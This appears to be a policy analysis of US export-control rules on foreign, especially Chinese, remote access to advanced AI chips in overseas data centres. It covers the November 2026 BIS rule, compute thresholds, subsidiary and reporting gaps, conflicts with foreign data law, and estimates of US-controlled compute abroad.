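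- shipping advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider that will use them for such training;
- putting chips that a provider already has to that use;
- supporting such training in any way, if the supporter is a US person.

A party needed a licence only if it knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Such knowledge must be rare, because a company training a general-purpose language model has no reason to tell its cloud provider about a military customer, and may not have one yet. BIS warned companies not to deliberately avoid learning the facts. It also threatened to put foreign companies that trained such models on the Entity List even if they had broken no rule, which was probably the more effective part of the guidance.

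The second activity on the list relies on BIS's unusual definition of an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. A chip can therefore be "transferred" while it stays in the same rack and belongs to the same company. BIS relied on this definition again in 2026.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Many in Congress thought BIS needed a new law. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that BIS can license under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Secretary of Commerce finds that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Negligent access would also count. Latham & Watkins point out that the bill would only grant the power, and that BIS would then have to decide which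 items and customers needed a licence. A Senate version is more specific about AI and mentions training models that could help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out offensive cyber operations.

The Remote Access Security Act has not become law. The House passed a first version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker entry, *Remote Access Security Act*.

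Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version in December 2025, argued that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners train models on American chips remotely. Less than a year later, BIS began requiring such a license without any amendment to the 2018 Act.

### Section 744.24

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) avoided the problem by applying the licence requirement to the chips. Under new section 744.24, set out in its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export advanced chips, reexport them (ship them from one foreign country to another) or transfer them in-country if it knows that they are for a data centre that will give certain customers a large amount of computing power. Remote access itself does not require a licence.

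According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the section covers export classifications 3A090 (advanced chips) and 4A090 (computers containing them), related entries for other products containing such chips, and the associated software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply, so building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the need for a licence.

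BIS also kept an older rule that gives it jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are going. A Japanese company can therefore need a US licence to use chips made in Taiwan at a data centre in Malaysia.

The section covers corporate customers headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, and those anywhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. For this purpose, China includes Hong Kong. The D:5 group has more than 20 countries, including Iran and North Korea, but very few have companies that could rent chips on this scale, so in practice this is mainly a rule about China.

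The parent test closes a gap in the 2024 proposal. A Chinese group's Delaware subsidiary might have escaped that proposal, but it counts as Chinese under section 744.24. However, the new test depends on there being a parent company. If a group of Chinese engineers owns a company directly and runs it from Singapore, the company appears to fall outside the section's wording unless officials decide that its real headquarters are in China. BIS does require data centres and chip exporters to look into any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries, presumably so that they treat it as a warning sign.

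Whether a company needs a licence depends on what it knows at the time of the transaction. As in the 2024 proposal, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. The access can also be indirect. If the developer in the invented case were Chinese and rented through the reseller in country C, the US provider would need a licence once it realised who was probably using the chips. If the reseller successfully hid the developer's identity, the provider would not have broken the rule. The duty might then fall on the reseller, since BIS extends it to any "other party making the transfer", but enforcing it in country C would be hard.

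**Changes of use.** A server maker may sell chips to a data centre that has only Malaysian customers. If the data centre takes on a large Chinese customer two years later, the duty falls on its owner or operator, because the server maker did not know about that customer at the time of the sale. Morrison Foerster notes that the duty applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale. This is the in-country transfer from the 2025 guidance, without the condition about weapons or military intelligence.

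BIS reviews licence applications case by case and has not announced a presumption of refusal, so a licence is possible but not guaranteed.

### The threshold in chips

BIS counts computing power as "significant" above 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. It handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so its TPP is the same for both lengths. The threshold therefore avoids the ambiguity about speed in Biden's order.

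The threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

About 340 B200s would also reach the threshold, at the speed assumed earlier for that chip. The ten thousand chips in the hypothetical case have a combined TPP of 160 million, more than 13 times the threshold.

A cluster of 760 chips is tiny by the standards of American developers. At 40 percent of peak speed, it performs about 3 × 10^17 operations per second, so a run at the threshold of Biden's order would take:

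10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about ten and a half years

No company would train a model that way, but the models Chinese companies release need far less computing. The same cluster could supply the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1 in about five months and of DeepSeek's V4-Pro in about a year. A Chinese developer that wanted to train V4-Pro abroad in 90 days would need about four times as many chips, well over the threshold. The new rule is much better designed on this point than Biden's order, whose capacity condition was about 130 times as high.

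The low threshold also covers customers who don't train models. Answering users' questions with a finished model can easily occupy 760 chips, and BIS says it wants to control both the training and the running of advanced models.

TPP measures a cluster's speed, not how long a customer uses it, so a company that rents 800 H100s for a week exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for three years does not. It is also not entirely clear whose chips should be added together. BIS refers to access for "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each customer, but Morrison Foerster's summary refers to companies in the plural. Ten unrelated Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold only if their chips were counted together. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on the counting method.

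### Linked data centres

BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 500 H100s at each of two sites that the same operator runs as a single system. The total is 1,000 chips, or 15.8 million TPP, and the operator needs a licence. If the sites belong to unrelated operators, each supplies 7.9 million TPP, and apparently neither needs a licence.

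The developer could then connect the two halves itself and train one model across them. The sites would be sharing a workload through a digital link, which is part of the definition, but neither operator would have set up the link, and they might not know about it. An operator that didn't know would probably not be breaking the rule. Four unlinked clusters just under the threshold have about enough computing power to train a model like V4-Pro in 90 days, if the developer can coordinate them efficiently. A run of 10^26 operations in the same time would need more than forty clusters, so splitting the work is a realistic way around the rule only for smaller models.

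### Existing services and the exception for recommender systems

Many data centres were already serving Chinese companies when BIS published the rule. Those above the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough, so a data centre's future supply of chips may depend on how quickly officials process applications. BIS is taking comments until 19 January, which leaves it four weeks to change the rule before the deadline.

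The penalty is surprisingly mild, as BIS threatens to restrict the data centre's future chip supplies but does not describe continued service as a violation in that clause. This may reflect legal caution, since an operator that keeps serving the same customer has not changed the chips' end use or end user.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media company shows each user. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption may be hard to enforce, because these systems can run on the same chips as language models. A Chinese company could rent 5,000 chips for its recommender and use them for something else at night. The operator would need a way to tell the two uses apart.

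### Licences for five more countries

BIS also now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. It considers chips sent there more likely than normal to end up elsewhere. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

Companies headquartered in the United States and subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is headquartered there are exempt, provided that whoever ships or transfers the chips files reports. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore supply its data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. This gives American companies an advantage in all five countries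 and could increase the share of computing they control there.

The reports should help officials trace chips, but the company shipping them will often not know who will rent them. The exemption also does not cover section 744.24, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence if it takes on a large Chinese customer.

BIS has warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions or further licence requirements, or put the companies involved on the Entity List.

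### Chips inside the United States

The new section does not seem to cover chips in American data centres. The licence is for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. Installing a chip in Texas is none of these, since an in-country transfer takes place within a foreign country. BIS refers to data centres "wherever located", but it describes the rule throughout as one about foreign or overseas data centres.

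If this reading is right, a Chinese company would need a licence to rent 1,000 chips in Malaysia but not to rent 100,000 in Texas. The 2009 opinion would still apply in Texas, so the provider would not have to ask where the customer came from. The older restrictions on helping with weapons or military intelligence remain, but they depend on the provider's knowledge.

Chips in the United States are less worrying in some ways. American officials can serve legal papers directly on a data centre in Texas, and the provider cannot invoke a host country's privacy law. But officials still have to know there is something to look for. The Remote Access Security Act would close the gap because it applies to any item under US export jurisdiction, which includes everything located in the United States. The Act therefore remains important even though BIS has acted without it.

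### Compared with the 2024 proposal

| | 2024 proposal | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Any foreign person | Companies with headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau |
| Who must act | US cloud providers and, through them, foreign resellers | Whoever exports or transfers the chips, including foreign owners and operators of data centres |
| Chips in the United States | Covered | Apparently not covered |
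| Use | Training of certain large models | Training or running models, except commercial recommender systems |
| Threshold | Left to later rules, probably a number of operations | 12,000,000 aggregate TPP |
| Timing | Report within 15 days, with no approval needed | Licence before the chips go to the new use |

The two measures overlap very little. Under the new rule, a provider must wait for an official's decision, so the government can stop a large Chinese rental before it starts. BIS also no longer depends on the cloud being American-owned, a dependence that was one of the earlier scheme's main weaknesses.

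The new rule gives BIS much narrower information than the 2024 report would have. An application would normally name the customer and describe the intended use, but it is a request to supply computing power, and a customer with 5,000 licensed chips might train one large model on them or twenty small ones. The 2024 report would have stated the expected number of operations and the dates of a particular training run. BIS could ask for such details as a condition of a licence, and could also require a foreign operator to check its other customers.

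The rule does not cover most foreign developers, including those in France and Saudi Arabia, because neither country is in Country Group D:5. A French company could rent 100,000 chips in Brazil and pass 10^26 operations within a month without BIS ever noticing. BIS would have to license a shipment of the chips to a data centre owned by a Brazilian company and might ask about its purpose, but it would not have that opportunity if the chips belonged to an American company.

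Chinese developers can also avoid notice by renting in the United States, keeping each cluster small, or training in China. A developer that expects a license to be refused has good reason to do one of these rather than let a provider apply.

### The case for licensing

The main argument for licensing remote access is consistency. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already required a licence to ship advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the shipment was going to a third country. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop companies getting around this requirement by renting the chips instead. (A recent executive order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) BIS is concerned about the finished model, which could help with weapons development, cyber-espionage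 or disinformation regardless of who owned the chips used to train it.

Evidence that Chinese companies use this route is fairly strong. The Institute for Security and Technology called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for those who cannot import the chips, and journalists have documented several large rentals. The rule is also moderate in that it does not cover small customers and applies only where someone knows, or has good reason to know, who the customer is.

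Licensing may also appeal to supporters of observation, because it forces providers to investigate their Chinese customers. But Egan and Heim's objection to a ban still applies to customers who expect a refusal and go elsewhere.

### Objections

One objection is that BIS cannot license remote access under the export control statute. Export Law Blog takes this view, and Senator McCormick's remark supports it. BIS has a good answer for new shipments, because sending a chip to Malaysia is plainly an export or reexport, and governments have long set conditions on how recipients will use controlled goods. Its answer is weaker for chips that are already installed, because it has to argue that a new customer logging in amounts to a transfer of hardware. A court might accept that argument, since the regulations define a transfer by end use and end user, but it might also ask why Congress was considering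 a separate law on remote access.

The procedure has also drawn criticism. BIS issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve such rules for emergencies. The Commerce Department had been under political pressure, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help it answer its critics. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the text. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Operators will therefore have to take questions about linked data centres to BIS, even though it did not write the rule.

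Other objections concern the rule's possible harms. The American Action Forum, a think tank, predicted in *AI Export Controls*, its analysis of the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill, that such controls would probably slow AI development in the United States as well as among its adversaries. The analysis did not cover this rule, and the exemption for American companies in the five countries may soften the effect. China may also retaliate. On 17 November, its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

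### The dispute over earlier deployments

In the rule, BIS also makes claims about data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access to chips before November 2026. Morrison Foerster call these claims "significant but contestable". If any of those arrangements already needed a licence, companies that sold or operated the chips without one could face large penalties.

The industry holds that renting access to chips was lawful before the BIS rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, takes the same view, citing the opinions of 2009 and 2014. Wiley says BIS has narrowed those opinions but not entirely overturned them.

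BIS could answer that the opinions never protected this kind of arrangement. In 2009 it warned that different facts might lead to different obligations, and a cluster reserved for one Chinese company for months is very different from the shared pool of machines it was then considering. It could also point out that the opinions were about providers of computing, while a company that ships chips abroad is an exporter. BIS describes its older controls as requiring a licence to export chips "for" companies headquartered in China. If "for" is read broadly, a shipment to a Malaysian data centre built for a single Chinese tenant might already have needed a licence.

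The second argument is stronger, but it would largely not cover operators who only rented out chips they already had. Both arguments also conflict with BIS's May 2025 guidance. Its condition about weapons and military intelligence would have been pointless if every shipment of chips for training Chinese companies' models had already needed a licence.

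## What makes a data centre abroad US-controlled

In the invented case, a US company owns the chips in country B and rents them straight to the developer. Many real sites divide the work among several companies, so people can mean quite different things when they call a data centre US-controlled. A US company may:

- own the building;
- own the chips;
- operate the cloud service;
- rent most of the capacity as main tenant;
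- have designed the chips and nothing more, in which case US export law still applies to them.

Each role gives the company different information about who is training models, and US officials have different powers over it.

### What each company can observe

A data centre's landlord knows who the tenants are, how much electricity they use and when new servers arrive. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, ten thousand chips draw about 14 megawatts, so a landlord would almost certainly notice a large cluster. But when the tenant is a cloud company, the landlord does not know that company's customers. US officials can subpoena an American landlord's leases and electricity records. The 2024 proposal did not require landlords to report, because they rent out space rather than computing power.

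A company that owns the chips and leases them to an operator knows how many there are and where they should be. It normally has no access to the operator's customer accounts, and it may receive the same rent whether the chips are busy or idle. Leasing servers for someone else to manage may not count as offering infrastructure as a service (IaaS) under the 2024 definitions. Export law fits this company better, because it may need a licence before handing advanced chips to a new user.

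The operator knows far more about the customer than the others do because it keeps the account and usage records. The reporting duty in the 2024 proposal was meant for operators, but an operator may not know who a reseller's customers are. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that resellers guard customer information as a valuable asset and that their suppliers often have no reason to hold it. The coalition also doubted that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the proposal's legal basis, lets the Commerce Department regulate the transmission of information.

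A main tenant that trains its own models knows the details of those training runs but not of other tenants' runs. If the tenant is American, US officials can question it under the Defense Production Act. They can also infer that the chips it is using are not available to a foreign developer. If the tenant rents some of its capacity to others, it becomes their cloud provider, and the 2024 proposal would have treated it as one.

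The chip designer, usually Nvidia, knows the first buyer and perhaps a little more from support contracts, but not who logs in. BIS can learn some of this through the conditions it sets for licences. For example, a January 2026 rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the applicant to show that the recipient will use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. The applicant must also list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS can therefore obtain customers' names from a cloud with no American owner, but only where a licence is required. The list will also omit customers who arrive after the application, unless BIS requires updates.

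### Branches and subsidiaries

The argument for reporting assumes that US law applies to US-controlled clouds abroad. Under the 2024 proposal, whether it applied depended more on where a cloud's owner had registered the company than on who controlled the cloud.

An American company can operate abroad through a branch, which is legally part of the company, or through a subsidiary, which is a separate company it owns. The definition of a US person included foreign branches. Commenters had asked BIS in 2021 to leave subsidiaries out, arguing that Trump's order concerned threats from US cloud products, not from foreign subsidiaries' products. BIS agreed. According to the Department of Commerce's preamble, a US provider's foreign subsidiary "is not considered to be" a US provider. The regulatory text has no such sentence, but a company formed under Irish law, for example, would not normally meet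 the definition of a US person anyway.

BIS did not settle whether the subsidiary would instead be a foreign reseller. A reseller must have an account with the provider, but BIS defined an account as any formal business relationship for providing IaaS in which someone records the details of the transactions. An American parent's agreement to supply computing power to its Irish subsidiary would probably count as an account. The parent would then have the same duties towards the subsidiary as towards an unrelated reseller. But a subsidiary that owns the chips is not reselling anything that belongs to its parent.

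The outcome depends on who owns the chips and who signs the contract with the foreign developer:

| Owner of the chips | Company that signs | Probable result for a covered training run |
|---|---|---|
| US parent | US parent | Parent reports |
| US parent | Foreign subsidiary | Subsidiary counts as a reseller and reports through its parent |
| Foreign subsidiary | US parent | Parent reports |
| Foreign subsidiary | Foreign subsidiary | Nobody reports |

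A US parent that signs the contract for chips its subsidiary owns might have to report a developer's training run even though it never had to verify who the developer was. The reporting duty applied to every US provider, meaning any US person that offers any IaaS product. The identification rules applied only to US providers "of U.S. IaaS products", which are products that a US person owns or that are operated in the United States.

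A government lawyer could still argue that the rule covers the last arrangement. Read literally, the text required a US provider to report any covered transaction it had knowledge of, not just its own, and an American parent whose sales staff had negotiated the deal would know about it. The preamble, however, describes the duty as covering transactions that the provider itself has engaged in or will engage in. The lawyer might also argue that engineers in Seattle who run a foreign data centre remotely are operating it within the United States, although the definition more naturally refers to where the machines are.

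BIS also left out an obvious safeguard against providers restructuring to avoid reports. Its definition of a transaction included arrangements designed to evade section 7.307, on barring foreign hackers, but did not mention evasion of section 7.308, on training runs. A provider that moved its chips and contracts into a subsidiary for this purpose would not clearly have broken the rule.

This is a large gap because big American clouds already work through subsidiaries. Amazon's standard terms make a Luxembourg company, Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, the contracting party for most customers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Microsoft and Google use Irish companies for many customers in the region. Local subsidiaries often own the data centres too. These arrangements predate the proposed rule and have ordinary explanations, such as tax and local law. Much of the American clouds' business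 abroad might therefore have fallen outside the reporting duty, although the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin expected the proposal to have a worldwide impact, since US companies dominate cloud services and the rule would cover training outside the United States.

US law could extend to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Since 2012, for example, the United States has been able to penalise American parent companies when their foreign subsidiaries trade with Iran. But BIS took its definition of a US person from the 2021 order, so a president would probably need to amend that order to include subsidiaries.

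BIS already used a different standard for chip exports to Chinese companies. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) explains that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence to receive advanced chips, even if the company itself is elsewhere. That requirement dates from 17 November 2023, about ten weeks before BIS published the cloud proposal. BIS was therefore treating a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary as Chinese for chip exports when it proposed to treat an American group's Singapore subsidiary as foreign for cloud reporting.

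The November 2026 rule uses the parent test for American companies as well. Amazon's Luxembourg company has an American ultimate parent, so it should qualify for the exemption from the new chip licences in Malaysia and the other four countries. Under the 2024 proposal, the same company would have been a foreign person. If the reporting duty were revived with the 2026 test, it would cover most of the arrangements that the 2024 text missed.

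### Conflicts with foreign law

Extending the duty to subsidiaries would create another problem, because a subsidiary must obey the law of the country where it operates. If country B is in the European Union, for example, the provider there would have to report the developer from country A to the US government while also complying with EU law.

Much of the report would raise no problem under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects information about individuals. The developer's company name, the number of operations, the type of chip and the dates of the run are not normally personal data. The founders' names and the engineers' email addresses are personal data, and their IP addresses usually are too. The GDPR protects these people even if they live outside Europe, because the provider processes their data through its European business.

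The provider would need a legal basis for sending this information. A legal obligation counts only if it comes from EU or member state law, so an American regulation would not qualify. The provider could argue that it has a legitimate interest in complying, which European regulators would weigh against the individuals' rights. It would also need to satisfy separate rules on sending data outside the EU. Under Article 48, a demand from a foreign court or agency is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, although the provider may be able to rely on other grounds for the transfer. Whether a standing duty to report is such a demand is debatable, but a follow-up request from BIS about a particular customer looks much more like one. The maximum fine is 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

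BIS said little about this. In response to comments on the 2021 notice, the Department of Commerce said it had tried to make the proposal consistent with international obligations, either because the information was not protected or because an exemption applied. It did not specify which information or exemption. BIS could avoid most of the difficulty by asking for the company's name and the details of the training run, and leaving the individuals' data with the provider. It would then have less information about who is behind a shell company.

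Other European rules protect business information. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if this would conflict with European or national law. This requirement clearly applies to customers' files, but less clearly to a provider's own billing records. A 1968 French law, often called the blocking statute, restricts giving commercial and technical information to foreign authorities. The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that this statute did not prevent American courts from ordering a French company to produce evidence. A provider could therefore face penalties in one country for obeying the other.

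Localisation rules require companies to keep certain data in the country. If country B only requires a copy to stay there, the provider can send another copy to the US government, but if the records may not leave at all, reporting them would break country B's law. China's Data Security Law of 2021, for example, forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval.

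### The CLOUD Act as a precedent

The closest precedent is a dispute over a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. US investigators obtained a warrant for the emails in 2013. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that the warrant did not apply abroad, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress ended the dispute in March 2018 by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data is.

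The CLOUD Act is broader than the 2024 proposal because it covers records within a provider's "control". If an American parent can obtain its Irish subsidiary's records, a US court may order the parent to produce them, whichever company signed the customer's contract. BIS excluded such subsidiaries from its proposed reporting duty, although investigators could often obtain their records.

But the CLOUD Act does not replace reporting, because investigators still need a reason to look into a particular customer. A training run is usually not a crime, so they may never have that reason.

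European governments and customers have continued to resist. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval. Amazon has set up a separate European Sovereign Cloud through German companies, with staff who live in the EU. Amazon still owns it, so a US order may reach its records despite the separate management. The CLOUD Act also lets the US make agreements with other countries under which each side's investigators can request data directly from the other's providers. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements, and the EU began negotiating one in 2019.

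US orders to American companies' foreign subsidiaries can meet resistance abroad. In 1982 the Reagan administration extended a ban on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to such subsidiaries in Europe, but a Dutch court ordered one of them, Sensor Nederland, to deliver its goods anyway. Reagan lifted the ban within months. A reporting duty is much less intrusive than a trade ban, but the telecommunications advisory committee NSTAC, quoted by the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, warned that identity checks on foreign customers could increase "friction with key U.S. allies".

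### Four kinds of site

These distinctions lead to different results at real data centres. Companies announced two of the projects below in 2025, and the table describes those two as planned.

| Site | Building | Chips | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google at Eemshaven, Netherlands | Google | Google | Google |
| Microsoft's expansion with Khazna, United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Khazna | Microsoft | Microsoft |
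| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 | Not clearly disclosed | OpenAI and Oracle |
| YTL AI Cloud, Malaysia | YTL | YTL | YTL |

Google built the data centre at Eemshaven, runs the cloud there, designs some of the chips and can see all the accounts and usage. But a European developer's contract would probably be with one of Google's European companies. If a European company also owned the chips, the 2024 proposal would not have required Google to report the developer's training run. US officials could still seek the records under the CLOUD Act if they had a reason to investigate.

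In November 2025 Microsoft and the Emirati technology company G42 announced another 200 megawatts of data centre capacity in the UAE, which G42's subsidiary Khazna would provide. Khazna would know how much power Microsoft was using but not which customers were using the capacity. Local ownership of the building changes little about who can see which customers use the service, as long as Microsoft operates it.

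Chip licences give BIS more influence in Abu Dhabi than at Eemshaven. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the November rule added licence requirements for five new countries and restored older requirements for three groups of countries. One of these groups, D:4, includes the UAE. The exemption for American companies seems to apply only in the five new countries, so Microsoft would need a licence to ship advanced chips to Abu Dhabi but not to Malaysia.

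In September 2025, Microsoft agreed to rent finished computing capacity, rather than halls, in Narvik, Norway, from a venture between the British company Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker. If the American parent itself signed a contract to rent that capacity to a foreign developer, it would have to report a covered run under the 2024 text. If a Microsoft subsidiary instead rented the capacity from Nscale and signed with the developer, neither the subsidiary nor Nscale would be a US provider.

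Stargate UAE mixes several of these roles. Under the plan announced in May 2025, G42 would build a one-gigawatt cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, the cluster could run about 700,000 chips. OpenAI would see its own training runs in full, but a rule on foreign customers would not have covered them because OpenAI is American. The rule would have applied only if foreign developers could rent part of the cluster. If Oracle's American parent signed their contracts, it would have had to report covered runs. If an Oracle subsidiary signed, the reporting duty would have depended on who owned the chips and supplied the computing, which the companies have not made clear. The UAE has separately promised customer checks.

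**YTL AI Cloud.** YTL, a Malaysian group, owns and operates this cloud in Johor, using Nvidia chips. No US parent or operator has access to the customer accounts, so the 2024 proposal would not have applied to YTL's direct customers. Under the November 2026 rule, YTL needs a licence for new advanced chips because Malaysia is one of the five countries. BIS could then ask YTL to check its customers and list some of its remote users, as it does for exports to China. For chips YTL already has, the licence requirement would depend on whether it has a large Chinese customer. A similar locally owned cloud in Norway would not normally need a licence even for new chips, so BIS would not have the same opportunity to ask about its customers.

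## How much training abroad takes place in US-controlled clouds

American companies probably run more than half of the AI computing capacity outside the United States. But most of the foreign developers that train very large models are Chinese, and in the offshore rentals that journalists have described in most detail, the chips belong to other Asian companies. The second premise of the argument for reporting is that enough offshore training takes place in US-controlled clouds. That premise therefore holds much better for capacity in general than for the developers US officials worry about most.

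### Who owns the chips

The most detailed public data on ownership come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips Nvidia and its competitors have delivered, mainly from the sellers' revenue, and divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, so a Google chip with 2.3 times the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 counts as 2.3.

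Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This share includes Meta, which has no cloud division, and the data do not cover where the chips are or who uses them. Smaller buyers, such as a local cloud in Malaysia or Norway, are grouped into a large category called "Other". Epoch AI's separate database of large data centres gives locations but covers only a minority of the world's AI computing.

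In October 2026, Epoch AI added location estimates based on customs records and domestic production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which leaves about 18 percent for the rest of the world. Customs records can miss chips that move on after their first stop. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nvidia's invoices are even less reliable for locating chips. The Chinese business magazine Caijing (2026) reports that Singapore accounts for about 22 percent of Nvidia's billing, although more than 99 percent of the chips billed there go elsewhere.

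Based on the two estimates, the five companies' share of capacity outside the United States and China could be anything from about a tenth to almost everything. The companies own 71 percent of the world total, and the United States hosts 72 percent. They cannot keep all their chips in the United States, because xAI's American clusters alone make up about 3 percent of the world total. At least two of the 18 percentage points outside the United States and China must therefore belong to the five companies, but they could own nearly all 18.

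### Who runs the data centres

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked up who operates each data centre. They searched for projects in 193 countries with an AI search tool, checked the results by hand, and found 775 projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion. Because few projects disclose how many chips they have, the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

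| Operator | Share of all investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| US company | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company, outside the US and China | 11% | 19% |
| Not identified | 36% | 25% |

If the unidentified AI projects had the same mix of operators as the others, the American share would be 75 percent. American companies ran only 27 percent of the AI projects by number, so their projects were much larger than average.

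These shares have several limitations. Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction in Malaysia and the Gulf. They included planned projects, some of which may never open, and expected to have missed many projects in China. They also counted a company as an operator if it ran the building or provided the cloud service, so their list of American operators includes Equinix, which is mainly a landlord.

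Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute have counted cloud regions, the groups of data centres that a cloud's customers can choose as a location. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, maps the regions where public clouds offered AI chips. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a later paper by the same researchers, distinguishes between the country where the AI computing capacity is located, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the source of the chips.

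ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that a study found AI data centres in only 33 countries. According to the blog Daily Planet, the study covered 225 cloud regions and nine providers with roughly 70 percent of the market, mainly American companies and Chinese ones such as Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. Counting regions shows which countries a customer can choose from but gives little indication of how much computing power each has, because a region counts once whether it has five hundred AI chips or fifty thousand. The count also misses clusters that a smaller company builds for a single customer, an arrangement through which several Chinese developers rent.

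American operators seem to be less dominant in Southeast Asia. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) estimates that 84 percent of capacity there is colocation, where a landlord provides the building, power and cooling for other companies' servers. American private equity firms own four of the ten largest landlords, but the 2024 proposal would not have required landlords to report.

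### From capacity to training runs

Most of this capacity is not training large models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading American developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, roughly 30 percent of the world total. OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and training and about half for serving users. The large cloud companies also use their chips for their own products, such as advertising and search, and Epoch AI cannot tell whether this takes more or less computing than their cloud rentals.

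A rough estimate of how many chips are left for foreign developers starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies sold from 2022 to 2025. One step comes from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), which subtracts the chips of companies without a cloud business, those sold to China and those serving American frontier developers. That leaves about 9 million, or 45 percent, available to rent worldwide.

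| Step | Share assumed | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Sold worldwide, 2022–2025 | | 20 million |
| Outside the United States and China | 18% | 3.6 million |
| In US-operated data centres | 56–75% | 2.0–2.7 million |
| Available to rent | 45% | 0.9–1.2 million |
| Used for research and training | 50% | 450,000–600,000 |
| Used by foreign developers of large models | 10–50% | 45,000–300,000 |

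The last share is a guess, since no provider publishes it, and the two before it are worldwide averages applied to data centres abroad. The true number could easily be several times higher or lower than this range.

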